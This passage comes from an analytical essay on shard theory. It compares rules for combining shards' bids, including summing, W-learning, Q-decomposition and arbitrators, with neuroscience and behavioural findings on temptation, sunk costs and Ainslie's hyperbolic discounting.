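Both sides presented their results in March 2026 at *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium on split brains. Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients had done a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking and had shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan defended the earlier findings from the Italian patients. The groups studied different people, whose brains may have adapted differently after surgery, so both could be right about their own patients.

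Of all these cases, a complete cut comes closest to producing a private store, but it divides the brain by hemisphere rather than by value. When the experimenter touched TJ's left hand and asked her to respond with her right, both halves of her brain were presumably trying to do the task, but only one had felt the touch. By contrast, the juice-shard and adult-shard in Pope and Turner's baby have the same information but favour different actions.

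BT's case gives some reason to doubt that shards in an intact brain are isolated from each other, since he passed every test with only a centimetre of remaining fibres. His brain had about six years to reorganise before the researchers first tested him, and other patients with a similar remnant had more trouble soon after surgery. But an intact brain has far more connections than his, so if its shards did have separate beliefs, the cause would have to be something other than a lack of connections.

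### One store or several

For people with an intact brain, the results moderately favour one store that a person reads selectively. If people read one store selectively, a good cue or an indirect test should often reveal knowledge that free recall misses, and the studies of dissociative identity disorder found this. Several stores could produce the same results only if information leaked between them or each kept its own copy, and then they would behave much like one store. The support is only moderate because the samples are small and no study compared two values in the same person. A single store could also contain contradictory records, so these results don't rule out Lewis's kind of fragmentation.

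Finding that a correction reached one value but not another would reverse the judgement. Suppose a woman learns that a green key opens a cupboard holding both snacks and a telephone. Later, while getting a snack, she finds that the lock has changed and a blue key now opens it. An hour afterwards, in the same room and mood, she wants to ring a friend. She confidently picks up the green key, and a reaction-time test like the one Huntjens used shows no sign that she recognises the blue one. When she next wants a snack, she goes straight to the blue key.

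Habit could explain her picking up the green key, but it couldn't explain why she no longer recognised the blue one. Wishful thinking wouldn't explain it either, since a mistake about the lock wouldn't help satisfy either desire. If many healthy people repeatedly behaved like this, a private store of beliefs for each desire would be the better explanation.

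## How bids for plans could be combined

Chan noted that shard theory leaves open the form and weight of bids, how the planner works, and how the bids become an action. Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap between simple reflexes and shards that negotiate, and said he had been writing out code for how a mind made of shards might plan.

Pope and Turner describe a bid as a learned push for or against a plan, which slightly narrows how bids could be combined. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner adds that the strength of a subshard's activation is roughly how much control it has over the "logits" of the next thought. Logits are the raw scores that a neural network gives its options before converting them into probabilities. A bid therefore changes the odds of what a person thinks or does next, and the next thought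 may be about which plans to consider.

### Turner's planning loop

Turner's essay also contains the sketch in code of an agent that wants diamonds. The agent plans as follows:

1. It starts with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Its world model predicts what would follow, and the diamond-shard gives that prediction a score.
2. The world model generates five possible revisions to the current plan.
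3. The agent goes through the revisions one at a time, predicting what each revised plan would lead to. If the diamond-shard scores the prediction higher than the current plan's, the revised plan replaces the current one.
4. The agent generates more revisions and continues until it finds no improvement. It then carries out the plan, which may consist of running a different kind of search.

As written, the third step of the code mistakenly passes the old plan to the world model instead of the revised one, so no revision would ever count as an improvement. Turner's comments in the code make the intention clear.

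Suppose the agent first considers searching a nearby cave, where it expects to find two diamonds. That beats doing nothing, so it adopts the plan. Adding a lamp to the plan raises the prediction to three. None of the next five revisions it considers improves on that, so it sets off with its lamp.

Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy because it accepts each improvement as it comes, without examining every possible plan. It can easily miss a better plan whose first steps bring no gain by themselves. A laboratory for making diamonds might yield 50 of them, but buying a press yields none, so the agent will discard that step unless a single revision contains the whole project. The agent may also stop too soon because it happens to consider only unhelpful revisions. If one revision in ten would help, the chance that a batch of five contains no helpful revision is 0.9<sup>5</sup>,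 or about 59%.

Turner has reason to prefer a limited search, because choosing the top-scoring plan from an enormous range tends to select plans whose scores are mistakenly high. A local search also seems closer to how people plan an afternoon, starting with an ordinary idea and adjusting it.

The sketch has only one shard, so it has no bids to combine. In the code, the diamond-shard returns scores that the agent can compare, but Turner says elsewhere in the essay that a value need not rank its outputs, let alone rate them numerically. The two claims are compatible if the number describes how much a bid changes a plan's odds. One commenter on the essay described a shard this way, as something that takes a mental context and returns logits. Any influence that makes a plan more or less likely has a size in this sense, even if the shard never rates anything.

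### Adding the bids

If several shards feed into the same logits, the simplest assumption is that their effects add up, since artificial neurons add up their inputs. The total for a plan *p* in context *c* is then

*S(p)* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>*(c)* × *b*<sub>i</sub>*(p)*,

where *a*<sub>i</sub>*(c)* is how active shard *i* is in that context and *b*<sub>i</sub>*(p)* is the bid it makes on the plan when its activation is 1. This splits the earlier function *b(c, p)* into a part that depends on the context and a part that depends on the plan. The chance of choosing *p* is proportional to e<sup>*S(p)*</sup>, so

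*P(p)* = e<sup>*S(p)*</sup> / Σ<sub>q</sub> e<sup>*S(q)*</sup>,

where *q* runs over all the plans under consideration. Pope and Turner have not committed themselves to this rule, but it is explicit enough to work with.

Suppose a woman is considering three plans for a free afternoon. Her sweet-shard, health-shard and friendship-shard each bid on every plan, and each shard has an activation of 1.

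| Plan | Sweet-shard | Health-shard | Friendship-shard | Sum | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat cake alone | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Go for a run | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 25.9% |
| Meet a friend at a café | 2 | −2 | 5 | 5 | 70.5% |

The café has the highest sum, and she chooses it with a probability of about 0.71. Each extra point multiplies a plan's odds against any other plan by e, or about 2.7, so the café, which is one point ahead of the run, is 2.7 times as likely.

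Now suppose she sees a cake and her sweet-shard's activation doubles. The sums become 8 for the cake, 3 for the run and 7 for the café, and she eats the cake alone with a probability of about 0.73, although she has learned nothing new about cake, running or her friend. If the sweet-shard's activation is *a*, the three sums are 6*a* − 4, 5 − *a* and 2*a* + 3. As *a* gradually increases, her most likely plan changes abruptly from the run to the café at two thirds, and from the café to the cake at 1.75.

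The formula covers only plans that have come to mind. If she doesn't think of the café, the run becomes the most likely plan, at about 88%, so a shard that affects which plans she thinks of could change her afternoon without bidding on any finished plan. Similar plans also distort the result. If she thinks of a second café that is just as good as the first, and the formula counts them separately, the chance that she goes to one of them rises from 71% to 83%. A real person would probably decide whether to meet her friend before deciding where, which suggests that the rule should apply to a series of choices rather than to one long list of plans.

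The overall strength of the bids also affects the probabilities. Halving every activation leaves the café in first place but lowers its chance of being chosen to 55%, while doubling them raises it to 88%. If tiredness weakened all of a person's shards equally, the formula would predict more erratic choices but the same preferences.

Simple addition might also be wrong. Thinking about her health could make the cake less tempting, rather than just outweighing the temptation. The sweet-shard's activation would then depend on the health-shard, so a fixed bid of −4 could not describe the health-shard's effect.

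### Other rules for the same bids

If the strongest single bid wins, the woman eats the cake alone, because the sweet-shard's 6 is the highest bid in the table. If any bid below −1.5 vetoes a plan, only the run remains possible, but lowering the threshold to −3 would also allow the café. So even if we knew every bid exactly, we couldn't predict which plan she would choose without knowing the rule for combining them. These rules also leave out bargaining between shards.

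Engineers have tested several such rules in software. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house robot whose goals often conflict: it has to put out fires, pick up dirt, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. Each goal has its own part of the program, which uses Q-learning to estimate *Q(x, a)*, the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *x*, with later rewards counting for less.

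The parts then compete for control of the robot. In W-learning, which Humphrys introduced in *W-learning* (1995), control goes to the part that would lose the most if another part chose the action. Each part learns the size of this loss by comparing the reward it predicted for its preferred action with the reward it received when another part was in control.

A faster version, Negotiated W-learning, works when the parts share the same set of actions and can therefore calculate their losses at once. A part chosen at random leads first. Every other part *i* calculates

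*W*<sub>i</sub> = *Q*<sub>i</sub>*(x, a*<sub>i</sub>*)* − *Q*<sub>i</sub>*(x, a*<sub>k</sub>*)*,

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the action it prefers and *a*<sub>k</sub> is the leader's. The part with the largest loss takes over if its loss is larger than the one that put the current leader in charge. This repeats until no part can take over, which took an average of 2.3 rounds with eight parts.

We can apply W-learning to the woman's afternoon by treating her shards' bids as Q-values. If the sweet-shard leads first, its plan is the cake. The health-shard would lose 9 by getting the cake instead of the run, and the friendship-shard would lose 5 by missing the café, so the health-shard takes over with the run. The sweet-shard would now lose 7 and the friendship-shard 5. Neither loss exceeds 9, so she goes running. The result is the same whichever shard leads first. W-learning therefore favours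 a different plan from summing the bids, even though both methods take account of how strongly each shard favours one plan over another.

Humphrys gives an example of why losses can be a better guide than the strongest bid. Part A expects 1.1 from action 1 and 1 from action 2, while part B expects 0 from action 1 and 0.9 from action 2. The strongest bid is A's 1.1, which selects action 1 and gives the two parts a total of 1.1. W-learning selects action 2, for a total of 1.9, because B would lose 0.9 if action 1 were taken and A would lose only 0.1 if action 2 were taken.

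However, the robot did not score clearly higher with W-learning. The table shows each method's best average score, in points per 100 steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| A single Q-learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| A hand-written program with fixed priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning in which each part uses only its own inputs | 13.4 |
| A learned switch that chooses which part to obey | 13.6 |
| W-learning in which losses can depend on the full situation | 14.9 |
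| The strongest single bid | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

Humphrys thinks the strongest bid did well because the robot rarely faced choices like the one in his small example. Its actions were mostly movements, and two movements that were about equally good for one part usually led in similar directions and suited the other parts about equally too. He left open the choice between the two approaches. For the W-learning and strongest-bid methods, he used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to find good reward sizes for the parts. Some of the differences in the table may reflect how well that search went.

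In the simplest version of W-learning, the smoke-seeking part can't detect dirt, so it competes with the same average strength whether or not the dirt-seeking part favors the opposite direction. The score rose from 13.4 to 14.9 when each part's strength could depend on the full situation, although this took far more memory. This is modest evidence that competing parts do better when they have information about what they are competing against. Shards that share one world model would have that information.

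W-learning would require an addition to shard theory. Credit assignment responds to rewards that arrive, but W-learning also needs a signal for rewards that one part missed because another was in control. A world model could supply this signal by predicting what the rejected plan would have led to.

Humphrys also described adding up the parts' values, but he did not test it on the robot. He expected a sum to go wrong with many parts, because the majority could keep choosing safe options even when one part faced its last chance to reach its goal. A sum can also make the robot dither, never pursuing any goal to the end.

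### When every part expects to get its way next

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the sum more closely. In their design, each part has its own reward and reports a Q-value for every action. A central arbitrator then picks the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. They found that the whole agent learns the best overall policy if each part uses an algorithm called Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning on its own reward.

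A part that learns by Q-learning calculates an action's value as if it will choose every later action itself, whereas a part that learns by Sarsa uses the action the whole agent actually takes next, even if a different part chose that action.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that the Q-learning assumption can lead to very bad choices. Their example can be adapted to Pope and Turner's baby. Suppose that reaching the juice is worth 3 to her juice-shard, reaching the adult is worth 2 to her adult-shard, and she can reach only one of them. Each moment of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The total value is 3 for going to the juice and 2 for going to the adult.

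Waiting for a moment looks better than going to either the juice or the adult. The juice-shard values waiting at 2.7, assuming she will go for the juice next, and the adult-shard values it at 1.8, assuming she will go to the adult next. The total is 4.5, so she waits. The calculation is the same a moment later, so she never moves.

The general reason is that

Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>a</sub> *Q*<sub>i</sub>*(a)* ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *Q*<sub>i</sub>*(a)*.

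The left side adds up what each part would get from its own favourite action. The right side is the highest total the parts can get from a single action. When the parts disagree, the left side is larger, and the agent overrates any step that postpones the disagreement.

Laroche and colleagues compare the result to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and drink. The baby's case differs because her options aren't equally good. Waiting has the highest total, so a little randomness wouldn't stop her waiting. An agent can also get stuck without choosing to wait. In another of their examples, a character in a maze has three fruits around it, and every step towards one takes it further from the other two. If the agent gives enough weight to later rewards, it walks into a wall indefinitely.

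Sarsa avoids the trap because it values each action by what the baby will actually do next. If she would go for the juice after waiting, then waiting is worth 2.7 to the juice-shard and nothing to the adult-shard, which is less than the 3 she gets by going at once.

Laroche and colleagues compared three assumptions a part could make about the agent's later moves, using a simplified Pac-Man in which each fruit added 1 point and each ghost subtracted 10. When each part assumed it would control later moves, the agent got stuck if it gave a lot of weight to later rewards. With less weight on later rewards, it scored well, but its performance became unstable once the researchers added noise. When the parts assumed later moves would be random, the agent was too cautious to collect fruit near ghosts. When the parts predicted what the whole agent would do, it scored well and coped with noise.

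In shard theory, shards bid on plans instead of single steps, which avoids this problem only when the plans are complete. The plan "turn round, then drink the juice", for example, leaves no later choice for the adult-shard to be wrong about. But a planner like Turner's evaluates unfinished plans, so the adult-shard can still be wrong about the choices they leave open.

Suppose all activations are back at 1, and the woman with the free afternoon also considers going into town and deciding there. If each shard bids as though the outing will end in its favourite way, the bids are 6, 5 and 5. They total 16, far above the café's 5, so she goes into town, where putting off the decision again could look just as attractive. If every shard instead uses the same forecast of what she will do in town, with the chances from the table, the total falls to about 4.6. That is slightly below the café's bid,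 so she has no reason to put off the decision.

The risk of endless postponement gives shards a practical reason to share a forecast, particularly of the person's own behaviour. In Turner's example, a man uses such a forecast when he avoids a holiday home because he knows how he acts there. Since endless postponement brings few rewards, learning should favour minds whose shards use these forecasts. Still, people sometimes keep their options open for too long, so any sharing may be incomplete.

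### A common scale

To add up bids, the planner needs them in comparable units. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the units aren't comparable. They simulated a rabbit on a five-by-five grid, with one part of the program for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The rabbit chose the action with the highest total value. When they multiplied the wolf-avoiding part's rewards by 10, that part dominated the sum even though the wolf was no more dangerous, and the rabbit's final performance got worse.

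To solve this, Simpkins and Isbell added an arbitrator that learns from its own reward. It ignores the size of the parts' values and learns which part to follow in each situation, such as the wolf-avoiding part when the wolf is near. Its performance did not fall when the other rewards changed scale. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the arbitrator's reward. In this experiment, that reward was the same as the score used to judge the rabbit, which gave the arbitrator an advantage but doesn't explain why the change of scale didn't affect it.

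Simpkins and Isbell also cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no rule can meet every desirable condition. It adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with the parts of an agent as voters. The rule should work for any set of parts and choose an action whenever all of them prefer it. Its choice between two actions shouldn't depend on whether a third is available, and multiplying one part's values by a constant shouldn't change the result. With three or more actions, any rule that meets all these conditions lets one part win every time. Summing the parts' values violates the last condition, and the arbitrator works as a sort of benevolent dictator.

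The rules also differ in how comparable the shards' bids must be. If we subtract 2 from each of the sweet-shard's bids, they become 4, −3 and 0. The sums fall to 0, 2 and 3, so the café still leads, and Negotiated W-learning still selects the run because it uses only the differences between a shard's own bids. But the run and the café now tie for the strongest bid, and a veto below −1.5 rules out all three plans. The strongest-bid and veto rules therefore require the shards to share a zero point as well as units.

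Reward might give a person's shards a rough common scale, since the same kind of learning builds them all. Humphrys's genetic algorithm found reward sizes that made the robot's parts work well together, and natural selection might have done the same for the rewards people get from sugar and smiles. But natural selection could not have adjusted each learned shard separately, because people aren't born with shards for things like cafés. A single valence signal like the one Byrnes proposes would provide a common scale more directly.

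A theory that only describes people doesn't need a fair scale for bids. If bids are effects on logits, they already have a common unit, and a shard whose bids are ten times as large just has more influence. But bids are hard to measure separately from activations. The formula multiplies the two, so doubling a shard's activation and halving all its bids would leave every choice unchanged. Someone who watched the woman on one afternoon could estimate at most the product of activation and bid. To learn how the context changes the sweet-shard's activation, they would have to see her with and without the cake in view, and the bids would have to stay the same.

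### Selection in the brain

Guyenet's description of the lamprey, in which the striatum lets the strongest signal through, belongs to a wider body of research on the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures beneath the cortex that includes the striatum. According to *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*, a review of this research, the basal ganglia may have evolved as a central device for settling conflicts over limited resources. For example, the systems for feeding and defence can't both control an animal's body at once. An influential model describes parallel channels that run from areas of the cortex through the basal ganglia and back to the same areas.

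According to *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, such a device should usually select the option with the strongest support. It should also stop the losing options from interfering and switch cleanly from one option to another, which a baby dithering between two rooms fails to do.

Evidence that the basal ganglia select a winner doesn't establish whether the brain adds the shards' bids together first. The options in these accounts are courses of action, whereas shards are influences on them. Hunger, a smell and an old habit could all add to the support for approaching food before that option competes with running away. If the woman's brain works like this, the sums 2, 4 and 5 compete, and the café wins. If each shard has its own channel, the strongest bids compete, and the cake wins.

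It is also unclear how the brain would represent a bid against a plan. The basal ganglia contain two main pathways, direct and indirect, and *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* describes two views of how they work. On the classic view, the direct pathway promotes an action and the indirect pathway opposes it, much like bids for and against a plan. On a more recent view, the direct pathway selects the desired action and the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. The cake would then lose support because another plan was winning, even if nothing had counted against the cake itself.

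In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), Erin Rich and Joni Wallis recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as they chose between pictures that stood for different rewards. Many researchers connect this region, just above the eyes, with value. During a single choice, its activity alternated between a pattern associated with one option's value and a pattern associated with the other's. The way it alternated predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver.

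The recordings fit both Byrnes's view that people compare plans by thinking of them in turn and a planner that repeatedly compares a revised plan with the current one. They give less support to a planner that evaluates every option at once. But because each pattern represented the value of a whole option, the results don't show whether the brain had reached that value by adding up separate bids. To find out, researchers would need to track the contributions of, say, taste and health while an animal considered a single option.

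*The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in mice, the timing of signals in different layers suggested that layer 5 is where the values of options compete and one wins.

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), however, concluded from work on rats that value signals in this region help the animal learn from what happened and do not select its next action (*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*). If the same is true of monkeys, the alternating activity might show which option the animal was considering without determining its choice.

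## What happens when shards disagree

A shard that loses one choice can still influence the next. If a woman eats a cake because she has just seen it, her health-shard has lost, but the next morning that shard can affect whether she walks past the cake shop again. Pope and Turner use this idea to explain why people avoid temptation, and Udell applies it to decisions about careers and drugs.

### Avoiding temptation

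Pope and Turner's example is a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. They think a utility maximiser would have no reason to do this, because it could simply decide whether to buy sweets, whichever aisles it walked through. In shard theory, the route matters because the sight of sweets activates the sweet-shard. Suppose the sweet-shard pushes for buying sweets with a strength of 2 at the shop entrance and 8 in front of the shelves, while the health-shard pushes against it with a strength of 5 in both places. If the shopper enters the aisle, she will buy sweets. Her world model predicts this at the entrance, so the health-shard bids against entering and wins by 5 to 2.

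As in Turner's holiday-home example, the health-shard only has to respond to a forecast of the person's own behaviour. The sweet-shard could win in the same way by favouring a route past the bakery, but it has fewer chances because people tend to plan their routes when no sweets are in view.

An economist could explain the detour without shards by assuming that resisting temptation lowers the shopper's utility. The shopper would then avoid the aisle to save herself the effort, even if she was sure she wouldn't buy anything. Simple bidding predicts that she would take the shorter route if she expected to resist. If detours are common among people who expect to resist, that favors the economist's explanation, though a shard that responds to predicted discomfort could also produce them.

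Udell's *Shard Theory* describes a student with an offer from a law school that leads to a prestigious, well-paid career. The student dislikes their own egotistical streak and fears that the new surroundings would make it worse. They turn down the offer, although the money would help with their other goals. In Udell's explanation, legal success would keep rewarding the egotistical shard, so the student's other shards combine to refuse the offer while they "still have a veto".

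He says most people refuse heroin because, as with wireheading, they predict that the reward would build a shard that competes with everything else they care about. The shopper only has to keep one shard inactive for a few minutes, whereas the student and the person who refuses heroin are trying to control which shards they will have years from now.

A maximiser that knew its utility function could change would have a good reason to prevent the change, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. So Udell's claim that the student's decision is mysterious if people have fixed utility functions seems too strong. The utility model has more trouble explaining the streak the student already has and dislikes. Shard theory can explain both where that streak came from and why some surroundings would strengthen it.

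Udell also imagines someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully staying away from bars. A coalition of shards keeps the alcohol-shard inactive by steering the person away from anything connected with alcohol, but when the person comes across a drink, the alcohol-shard activates and takes over.

### Why people stick with a course

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and can't get back. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket is letting a sunk cost affect their decision, although leaving would cost them nothing more. Pope and Turner attribute this to active shards favouring the current course. Sitting in front of the screen presumably keeps activating the shards that favoured seeing the film, while little in the cinema activates a shard for going home.

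The general tendency of active shards to favour the current course explains why people sit through a film, but not why the ticket price should matter. Two people in adjacent seats see the same screen, whether they paid £5 or £50. Shard theory counts memories as part of a shard's context, so the memory of paying £50 could activate a shard against waste. But that shard would then explain the behaviour, and the general tendency would have little to do with it.

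Experiments on pigeons also test the explanation. In *Sunk Cost* (2012), Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe had pigeons peck a green key up to 20 times and then choose between returning to it and switching to a red key, which always gave food after 10 pecks. Before the choice, the green key went dark and the bird had to peck a white key in the centre, so staying took no less effort than switching.

For four of the pigeons, the green key gave food after 30 pecks, including those already made. With no pecks made, all four preferred the red key. After 10 pecks, they returned to the green key 76.5% of the time, although it needed 20 more pecks and the red key only 10. With so few birds, this result was not statistically significant (*p* = .07). After 15 pecks, they returned 87.8% of the time, which was significant, although the green key still needed 15 more pecks, five more than the red key.

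For another four pigeons, the number of pecks still required on the green key was random, regardless of how many they had already made. These birds strongly preferred the red key, however long they had been pecking the green one. If active shards simply favour the current course, both groups should have tended to carry on, since both had been doing the same thing just before the choice.

A shard theorist could reply that the two groups had learned different things. Every peck on the green key brought the first group closer to food, so credit assignment could strengthen a tendency to continue after pecking for a while. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Fujimaki and Sakagami, 2016) supports this reply. Its pigeons showed the effect only if they had previously received food after investing in the option that required more work. A shard theorist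 who replies this way keeps credit assignment but gives up the simpler claim about active shards. The reply also leaves a puzzle, because the first group had plenty of experience with the red key's shorter requirement and used that experience when they had made no pecks.

Some persistence may come from missing information. Pattison and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Navarro and Fantino in which half the trials required 10 pecks and the others required 40, 80 or 160. Once a pigeon had made 10 pecks without getting food, it would do better to start a new trial. Pigeons generally did so when a signal showed how many pecks they had made, and generally carried on without one. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many apparent sunk-cost errors in humans and animals are not errors, and that some persistence may help individuals learn. If so, a theory of values has less to explain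 here than Pope and Turner assumed.

### Ainslie's bargaining between selves

Pope and Turner also try to explain why people are more willing to wait for a slightly larger payment when both payments are far away. Offered $500 today or $505 tomorrow, people tend to take the $500. Offered $500 in 365 days or $505 in 366, they tend to choose the $505, although the extra wait is one day in both cases.

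Standard economic models can't produce this reversal because they multiply a reward's value by the same factor *δ* for each day of delay. The first choice is between 500 and 505*δ*. The second is between the same two amounts, both multiplied by *δ*<sup>365</sup>, which doesn't change their order.

Pope and Turner suggest that money in the near future activates different shards from money in the distant future, but they admit they don't yet have a satisfying explanation of why. Without one, the suggestion mostly restates the finding that preferences reverse, since a difference in active shards could explain any reversal.

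The psychiatrist George Ainslie had a more exact explanation decades earlier. He proposed that value falls hyperbolically with delay, steeply at first and then more gently. In a common version, a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has the present value

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.02 per day, $505 tomorrow is worth about $495 today, so the person takes the $500. From a year away, the $500 is worth $60.24 and the $505 is worth $60.70, so they prefer to wait.

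Someone with such a curve often makes plans and then abandons them. Suppose a man values an evening's drinking at 6 and a clear head the next day at 10, and *k* is 1 per day. A day in advance, the drinking is worth 3 and the clear head 3.33, so he plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drinking is worth 6 and the clear head only 5, so he drinks.

Ainslie's *“Eyes Open” Self-Control* describes a person's successive motivational states as engaged in "limited warfare". For example, a man trying to drink less wants to be sober on most evenings, but each evening he would like to make an exception for that one. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the man's selves on different evenings. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. The man can't make an agreement with his future selves, but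 he can treat tonight's choice as a test case, because drinking tonight makes it more likely that he will drink on other nights too.

Treating the choice as a test case changes the calculation. If the man thinks tonight's decision will settle what he does on four consecutive evenings, the drinking is worth

6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 12.5,

and the clear heads are worth

10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 12.8.

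He now stays sober, but he would still drink if only three evenings were at stake. The later evenings count for so much because hyperbolic curves flatten out at long delays. With a constant daily discount factor, adding evenings would multiply both totals by the same amount and so could never change his choice.

In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie argues that human foresight and hyperbolic discounting are enough to explain willpower. According to *“Eyes Open” Self-Control*, willpower requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. A person's desires can stay the same while their relative strength changes as the rewards get closer. Ainslie's theory is therefore both a forerunner of shard theory and a rival to it.

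Bulley and Schacter (2022) criticize Ainslie's theory for underspecifying the mental and neural mechanism of resolve, partly because evidence is lacking and partly because game theory doesn't specify a mechanism. Shard theory adds an explanation of where the competing desires come from and allows cues other than delay to strengthen them.

An experiment could test whether such cues matter by giving people a box of sweets that will unlock in an hour, with a transparent box for some and an opaque one for others. A hyperbolic curve alone predicts the same temptation in both cases, because the delay is the same. Shard theory predicts that the visible sweets will be harder to resist. But once we have measured *k*, Ainslie's curve predicts when a preference will reverse, and shard theory has no comparable formula.

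Both theories predict that some people will restrict their own future choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a special savings account. Customers who opened one couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. Even so, 202 (28.4%) accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the customers who received the offer than in the control group.

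Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about money now than about money later were significantly more likely to open an account. This links the reversal in the $500 example to a real decision to guard against it. But some customers may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives rather than from themselves. The result also doesn't favour shards over hyperbolic discounting, since a person could expect to spend the money under either theory.

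### What bargaining would require

Udell referred readers to Ainslie's work on addiction when he described shards as players in a game. Ainslie's players are one person at different times, but Udell's shards can be active at the same moment. To bargain, each shard would need something to offer and a reason to keep its side of the deal.

Baker's *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives some of the quantities that a theory of such bargaining would need. He imagines two shards, Fatman, which favours doughnuts, and Littleboy, which favours being thin. Their bidding power depends on the context:

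| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

Baker leaves open how contexts combine. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman has a power of 15 if the contexts add and 50 if they multiply. A second doughnut in the same room probably adds less than the first, but Baker doesn't know by how much. He also writes that Littleboy has slightly more power than Fatman in an unremarkable room, although the table gives them equal power. This small difference could let Littleboy choose the route whenever the person plans the day somewhere without doughnuts or mirrors.

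Baker suggests that shards might have access to one another's plans and to commitment devices, which penalise breaking a deal or make it impossible. He thinks humans certainly have both, but wants experiments to determine whether simpler AI systems do. He would reject a proposed set of shards if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behaviour, or if the function merely listed a move for every situation.

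An invented case based on Udell's binge drinker shows why shards might have something to trade. Suppose the man avoids the bar on nine evenings out of ten and binges on the tenth. The binge is worth 6 to his alcohol-shard and −8 to his health-shard. If he instead went to the bar on five of the ten evenings and had two drinks each time, each visit might be worth 2 to the alcohol-shard and −1 to the health-shard. Both shards would gain over the ten evenings, with the alcohol-shard getting 10 instead of 6 and the health-shard −5 instead of −8.

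The deal becomes hard to keep after the second drink, when the alcohol-shard is very active and continuing would make the evening worth 6 to it instead of 2. The deal holds only if the shard would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose the man's world model predicts that, after a binge, his other shards will keep him away from the bar on the remaining four evenings. The alcohol-shard would gain 4 tonight but lose 2 on each of those evenings, or 8 in total, so it does better if he goes home. This works only if the shard responds to drinks on future evenings as well as the one in front of him. On the fifth evening there are no later drinks to lose, so the deal would need to continue indefinitely.

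Ruthenis, in *Value Formation* (2022), doubts that shards could make such deals. In his account, learning would give heuristics a shared channel to signal how strongly each favours its action, because that helps to settle conflicts. But he sees no pressure for them to develop summaries of how they work or a common format that would make them intelligible to one another. In a later exchange with Turner, he said that shards wouldn't form alliances that changed as their interests changed. Some would come to activate together or inhibit each other, and the shards couldn't alter these connections themselves, though new rewards could.

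Turner's earlier point that a mind can learn to predict its own shards partly answers this. The drinker doesn't need to understand how his alcohol-shard works to predict that he will binge. Such predictions are enough for avoidance, and perhaps for threats, but they don't give one shard a way to make an offer to another. Ruthenis also allows that human shards may be more capable than fixed heuristics. Since people keep learning, their shards could adapt to one another, and he suggests it might be better to think of them as traders.

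One reader replied to Udell that sophisticated game theory between shards in the brain was unlikely. The reader was equally doubtful that coalitions of shards would preserve an AI's values, and thought a single goal-directed shard, or a merger of many shards, was more likely to do so. The reader still thought Udell's claims were interesting and testable, if shard theory really made them.

The sceptic seems right about most of the examples. A forecast of the person's future behaviour, with some bids for or against it, is enough to explain the sweets aisle, the law school and heroin. Even a new compromise wouldn't prove that shards had bargained, because a planner that looked for plans with broad support could also find it. The drinker who stops after two drinks is a harder case, because his alcohol-shard is strongest at that point. If he stopped only when he expected a binge to lead to fewer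 future visits, that would be some evidence for bargaining. But Ainslie could also explain it as one desire weighed over several evenings.

### One goal, one winner or many values

Udell's claim that perfect negotiation between shards would make a person behave like a utility maximiser has some mathematical support. Suppose that each shard *i* gives every plan *p* a value *u*<sub>i</sub>*(p)*, and that the shards never settle for a plan if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the rest. If they can also agree to choose between plans at random, the plan they settle on maximises

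Σ<sub>i</sub> *λ*<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>*(p)*

for some weights *λ*<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative. For the drinker, moderation beats the old pattern whatever the weights, because both shards prefer it. Whether it beats giving up alcohol entirely depends on them. If abstinence is worth 0 to both shards, moderation wins only when the alcohol-shard's weight is more than half the health-shard's.

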